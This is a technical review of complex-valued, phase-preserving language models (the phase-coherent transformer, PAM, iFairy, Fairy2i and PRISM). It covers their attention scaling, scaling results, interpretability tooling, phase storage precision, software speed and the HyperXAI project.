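A standard complex Transformer scores each query against each key by the real part of their Hermitian product, and it stays near chance on many tasks whose data is not complex-valued. Hioki traced this to the small scale of the scores. At the start of training, one token's scores for all the others had a standard deviation of 0.000065, so the model attended to every token equally and received almost no gradient to change this. Its attention was still uniform after 30,000 steps. Dividing each query and key by its norm and rescaling the score raised the initial standard deviation to 0.61. Accuracy at retrieving one token from a sequence of 2,048 then rose from chance to 100%.

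An earlier version of this work, *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (Hioki, 2026), attributed the failure to softmax, which makes tokens compete for attention. The September version withdraws that explanation because a gate without competition fails in the same way if the scores are not normalized. It also corrects several results, including accuracy on one text classification task, which fell from 100% to 66.5% when Hioki measured it on held-out data.

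In the scaling experiment, loss at evaluating nested lists fell from 0.996 to 0.849 as models grew from 0.10 million to 6.32 million parameters. The decline was almost exactly linear in the logarithm of model size, at 0.081 for each tenfold increase. Hioki cautions that this is one task and not a general scaling law. The experiment also included no real-valued model, so it can't show whether complex-valued models gain more from size than real-valued ones. In separate comparisons with the strongest real-valued alternative, the phase-coherent model scored higher on text classification (66.5% to 63.2%) but lower on two radio-signal tasks (34.5% to 36.3%, and 35.2% to 38.9%), where one would expect phase to help most.

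The largest models of this kind come from Vishwakarma and Agostino (2026), in *Phase-Associative Memory*. They trained five sizes, from 5 million to 100 million parameters, on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their model, PAM, uses modReLU and a normalization that rescales magnitudes. In place of attention, each head has a complex matrix S as its memory:

S_t = γ_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᴴ, with output y_t = S_t q_t.

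Here γ_t is a real decay, and v_t, k_t and q_t are token t's complex value, key and query. Apart from decay, an earlier token s contributes v_s times the Hermitian product k_sᴴq_t, so contributions with different phases can cancel.

PAM did worse than a real-valued version of the same design at every size, but the gap narrowed:

| Parameters | PAM loss | Real-valued loss | Ratio of perplexities |
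| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 5.56 | 4.78 | 2.18 |
| 100 million | 3.56 | 3.26 | 1.36 |

Straight lines fitted to the two models' losses on logarithmic axes cross at 4.5 billion parameters, but the same calculation with perplexity gives 550 million. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the models must match on both measures at the same size. The eightfold difference is a good reason not to rely on either estimate, and Vishwakarma and Agostino say that the larger one is not a literal forecast. The model's shape also changed with its size. Each layer's memory holds 24 times as many numbers in the 100-million-parameter model as in the 50-million-parameter one.

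They also argue that a complex model could get below 1.69, the estimated minimum loss for real-valued language models. This can't be right for PAM because, like those models, it outputs an ordinary probability for each possible next token. If three words are equally likely to come next, no model that outputs such probabilities can have an average loss below ln 3, about 1.10, whatever numbers it uses internally.

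Comparing models at equal parameter counts also favours complex ones, because a complex layer does about twice as much arithmetic as a real layer with the same number of parameters. PAM would therefore be further behind if the models were compared at equal computation.

### Would existing tools run unchanged?

All the standard tools would run on the real coordinates of these models, but their results would not be equally meaningful. Apart from the phase-preserving pair at the bottom of this table, the models need few new methods:

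| Model | Largest size | Where phase is arbitrary | Ordinary tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairy2i | 7 billion | nowhere | work as on LLaMA-2 |
| iFairy | 1.3 billion complex weights | inside attention heads | work on stacked coordinates |
| PAM | 100 million | hidden units and each coordinate of the residual stream | run, but single real coordinates mean little |
| Phase-coherent transformer | 6.3 million | hidden units and the residual stream | run, but single real coordinates mean little |

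Fairy2i is a real network written in complex notation. Before its weights are rounded, it computes exactly what LLaMA-2 does. Rounding restricts the weights, but the network is still real. If all the scaling factors are equal, one round of rounding forces each 2×2 block of real weights into one of sixteen patterns, eight with a single nonzero entry and eight with four entries of equal size. Researchers should recheck in Fairy2i any features they found in LLaMA-2, as they should after any heavy compression.

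iFairy has complex activations, but it applies a squared ReLU and its normalization separately to the real and imaginary parts, and its output layer reads both parts as one real vector. Its feed-forward units therefore have no arbitrary phase. Inside an attention head, no activation function separates the value weights from the output weights, so apart from rounding one can still rotate a value's phase and undo it. Real-valued Transformers have a similar freedom there.

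iFairy would cause more trouble for a circuit analysis that begins by discarding small weights. The trained model uses 1, −1, i and −i about equally often and has no zeros, so each unit connects to every unit in the next layer with roughly the same strength. The analyst would have to rank connections by the activations that pass through them.

In PAM and the phase-coherent transformer, modReLU leaves the phase of each hidden unit arbitrary. PAM's residual stream is somewhat easier to interpret because one of its gates takes the magnitude of each coordinate as input. Mixing coordinates changes that gate, but rotating a coordinate's phase does not, so the magnitudes of single coordinates are meaningful.

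Attention maps, which show how much each token draws on every other token, also differ between these models. The phase-coherent transformer has real-valued attention weights that don't change when its hidden units rotate, and Hioki could diagnose the failure of the standard design just by inspecting them. In PAM, the weight k_sᴴq_t is complex. Rotating all of a head's queries by 30° and its values by −30° rotates every weight by 30° but leaves the output unchanged, so a weight's phase is meaningful only relative to the phases of the other weights. A map of magnitudes alone would not show when tokens' contributions cancel.

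### Storing activations without losing phase

Researchers usually record activations with hooks, functions that copy a layer's input or output during a run. Yıldırım and Yücedağ used hooks on PRISM's complex encoder, so recording is possible, but the layout of the numbers can cause errors. PAM stores each complex number as an adjacent pair, while other networks put all the real parts first, so a hook written for one layout would pair the wrong coordinates in the other. Converting a complex array to an ordinary real type in PyTorch also discards the imaginary parts.

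Activations also take more storage. A vector of 1,536 complex numbers with 32-bit real and imaginary parts takes 12,288 bytes, four times as much as 1,536 real numbers at 16 bits. One layer's activations for a billion tokens would take about 12.3 terabytes instead of 3.1.

Storing the real and imaginary parts in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training that keeps about eight binary digits, would save space. Rounding a number this way changes its phase by at most about 0.2°, but the error can be much larger when rounded numbers nearly cancel in a sum. For example, adding 1.01 + 1.003i and −1 − i gives 0.01 + 0.003i, with a phase of 17°. BF16 rounds the first number to about 1.008 + i, so the sum becomes 0.008, with a phase of 0°. Yıldırım and Yücedağ trained their translation models in 32-bit precision to avoid this kind of error.

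Eight-bit activations, which iFairy uses, are coarser still. The step size is 1/127 of the largest entry in a token's vector. If a unit is about 1% as large as that entry, its real and imaginary parts can each only be −1, 0 or 1 steps. When both parts use the same scale, the unit's phase is therefore always a multiple of 45°. Researchers should store magnitudes along with phases and give little weight to the phases of small activations.

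Running totals of angles, as in Mamba-3, need even more care because neighbouring BF16 numbers near 1,000 radians are 4 radians apart, more than half a turn. Removing whole turns before storing the total avoids these large gaps.

Some models don't need precise phase values. The complex-valued audio generator in *Toward Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Waveform Generation* (2026) rounds phase by design to 128 levels, 2.8° apart.

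### Speed and missing software

Yıldırım and Yücedağ measured how many tokens per second PRISM and a Transformer could process in training on the same type of GPU:

| Sequence length and precision | Transformer | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 tokens, BF16 | 237,248 | 118,793 |
| 4,096 tokens, 32-bit | 90,486 | 91,602 |
| 16,384 tokens, BF16 | 166,419 | 132,226 |
| 16,384 tokens, 32-bit | 31,970 | 70,857 |

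In BF16, PRISM ran at half the Transformer's speed on the shorter sequences, but the gap shrank to about 26% on the longer ones, where attention takes a lot of compute. PyTorch has no BF16 kernels (low-level GPU routines) for complex numbers, so it leaves PRISM's Fourier transforms in 32-bit precision. The two models ran at the same speed at 32 bits, but mostly because the Transformer slowed down, and anyone choosing between them today would run the Transformer in BF16.

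Real-valued models are moving to lower precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format. It scored 62.58% on a knowledge benchmark, compared with 62.62% for 8-bit training. Complex-valued models would need comparable low-precision kernels to compete on cost.

Some complex-valued networks can use standard fast attention kernels. Wang and colleagues do this for iFairy by joining the real and imaginary parts into one longer real vector, though they note that current processors are not built for complex arithmetic.

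General software support is also uneven. *CNet* (Crasmaru, 2026) reports that a training step of a small complex-valued network took 0.38 milliseconds in PyTorch. PyTorch's compiler, which normally speeds networks up, generated no code for complex numbers and slowed the step to 0.73 milliseconds.

Crasmaru also warns that researchers who assemble complex networks from real parts have to check the gradient conventions case by case. Using the wrong convention can reverse the sign of an attribution score. For f = |z|² at z = i, the gradient-times-input score 2z·∂f/∂z is 2. If the software returns ∂f/∂z̄ instead and the tool doesn't correct for this, the score is −2.

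### Dictionaries and reports that ignore arbitrary phase

An ordinary sparse autoencoder should suit iFairy, while PAM and the phase-coherent transformer call for complex latents with a penalty on their magnitudes.

Researchers would also have to label features differently. With large dictionaries, they often ask a language model to name each latent from the passages that activate it most. For a complex latent, they could rank passages by activation magnitude, group the top ones by phase, and ask for a label for each group. If all the groups get the same label, phase probably adds little to that feature's meaning.

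Published phases should also not depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which training ended. For a hidden unit, a simple convention is to rotate it until its largest outgoing weight is a positive real number. Researchers could similarly rotate each coordinate of PAM's residual stream until an agreed word's embedding has a positive real value there. Neither convention works for the residual stream of the phase-coherent transformer, because its coordinates can mix. For that model, researchers would do better to report Hermitian products between whole vectors, such as a token's states at two depths.

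### Is scaling likely?

Phase-preserving language models seem unlikely to replace real-valued ones soon. They are slower on current software, and PAM's real-valued twin outperforms it at every size tested. *Why SWAVE May Not Be All You Need* (2026) reports similar results for a complex recurrent language model. In the model's early form, the gradients of the phase parameters were about a thousand times larger than those of all other parameters. A later complex version reached a perplexity of 22.0, and its real-valued successor reached 15.6. The paper attributes the improvement to other changes made at the same time, so the lower perplexity isn't evidence that complex numbers did harm, but they were evidently unnecessary.

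Complex numbers could still spread inside real-valued models, as they already have in rotary embeddings and Mamba-3's state. PRISM supports this view. The best design by Yıldırım and Yücedağ joins a phase-preserving complex stream to a real attention stream. On masked words in Wikipedia, it reached a perplexity of 4.94, compared with 5.28 for a Transformer and 6.06 for the model that relies mainly on complex layers. Replacing the complex stream with a real one raised perplexity to 5.55, so the complex part seems to contribute something that attention doesn't. In a model like this, ordinary tools would suit the real stream, and only the complex stream would need phase-aware tools.

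The theoretical case for scaling up is that phase can store relations in fewer dimensions. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) constructs tasks in which the answer depends on the relative phase of two tokens. A complex model can store this information in the phases of its state, while a real model limited to length-preserving updates needs separate dimensions for the pairs. But practical real-valued networks aren't limited to such updates, and the same paper cites findings that wider real networks can match complex ones.

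Some experiments are encouraging. Crasmaru's small complex language model matched a real-valued counterpart with the same number of parameters in less than half the training steps, though only at predicting characters of Shakespeare. The audio generator mentioned above improved clearly when its designers tripled its width from 512 to 1,536. Large phase-preserving networks seem most likely to be used for audio, radar and MRI, because the data have phases from the start. The case for using them for language would become much stronger if PAM's gap kept closing beyond 100 million parameters. A good test would be to train both versions at 1 billion parameters on a much larger text collection, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

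### The HyperXAI project

The European Union is funding HyperXAI, a project on explaining hypercomplex networks, which use complex numbers, quaternions and the larger systems that extend them. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, HyperXAI will study the mathematical foundations of explainable AI for these networks. It aims to develop explanation methods designed for them, run tests on several kinds of synthetic and public datasets, and produce a unified framework for interpreting the networks.

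The money comes from a staff-exchange programme, which pays for researchers to work at partner institutions. The coordinator is in Kraków, and the network includes researchers from Poland, Spain, Czechia, Latvia, Azerbaijan, Türkiye, Iraq, South Korea and Brazil. The plan also includes training schools and open publication.

The description doesn't specify which explanation methods the project will adapt, and it mentions language processing only as background. Its examples of suitable data are colour, multidimensional signals and spatial relations, so the results may apply more directly to image and signal networks than to language models. Synthetic datasets are a sensible choice because their designers can decide whether phase or magnitude determines the label, then check whether an explanation method identifies the right one.
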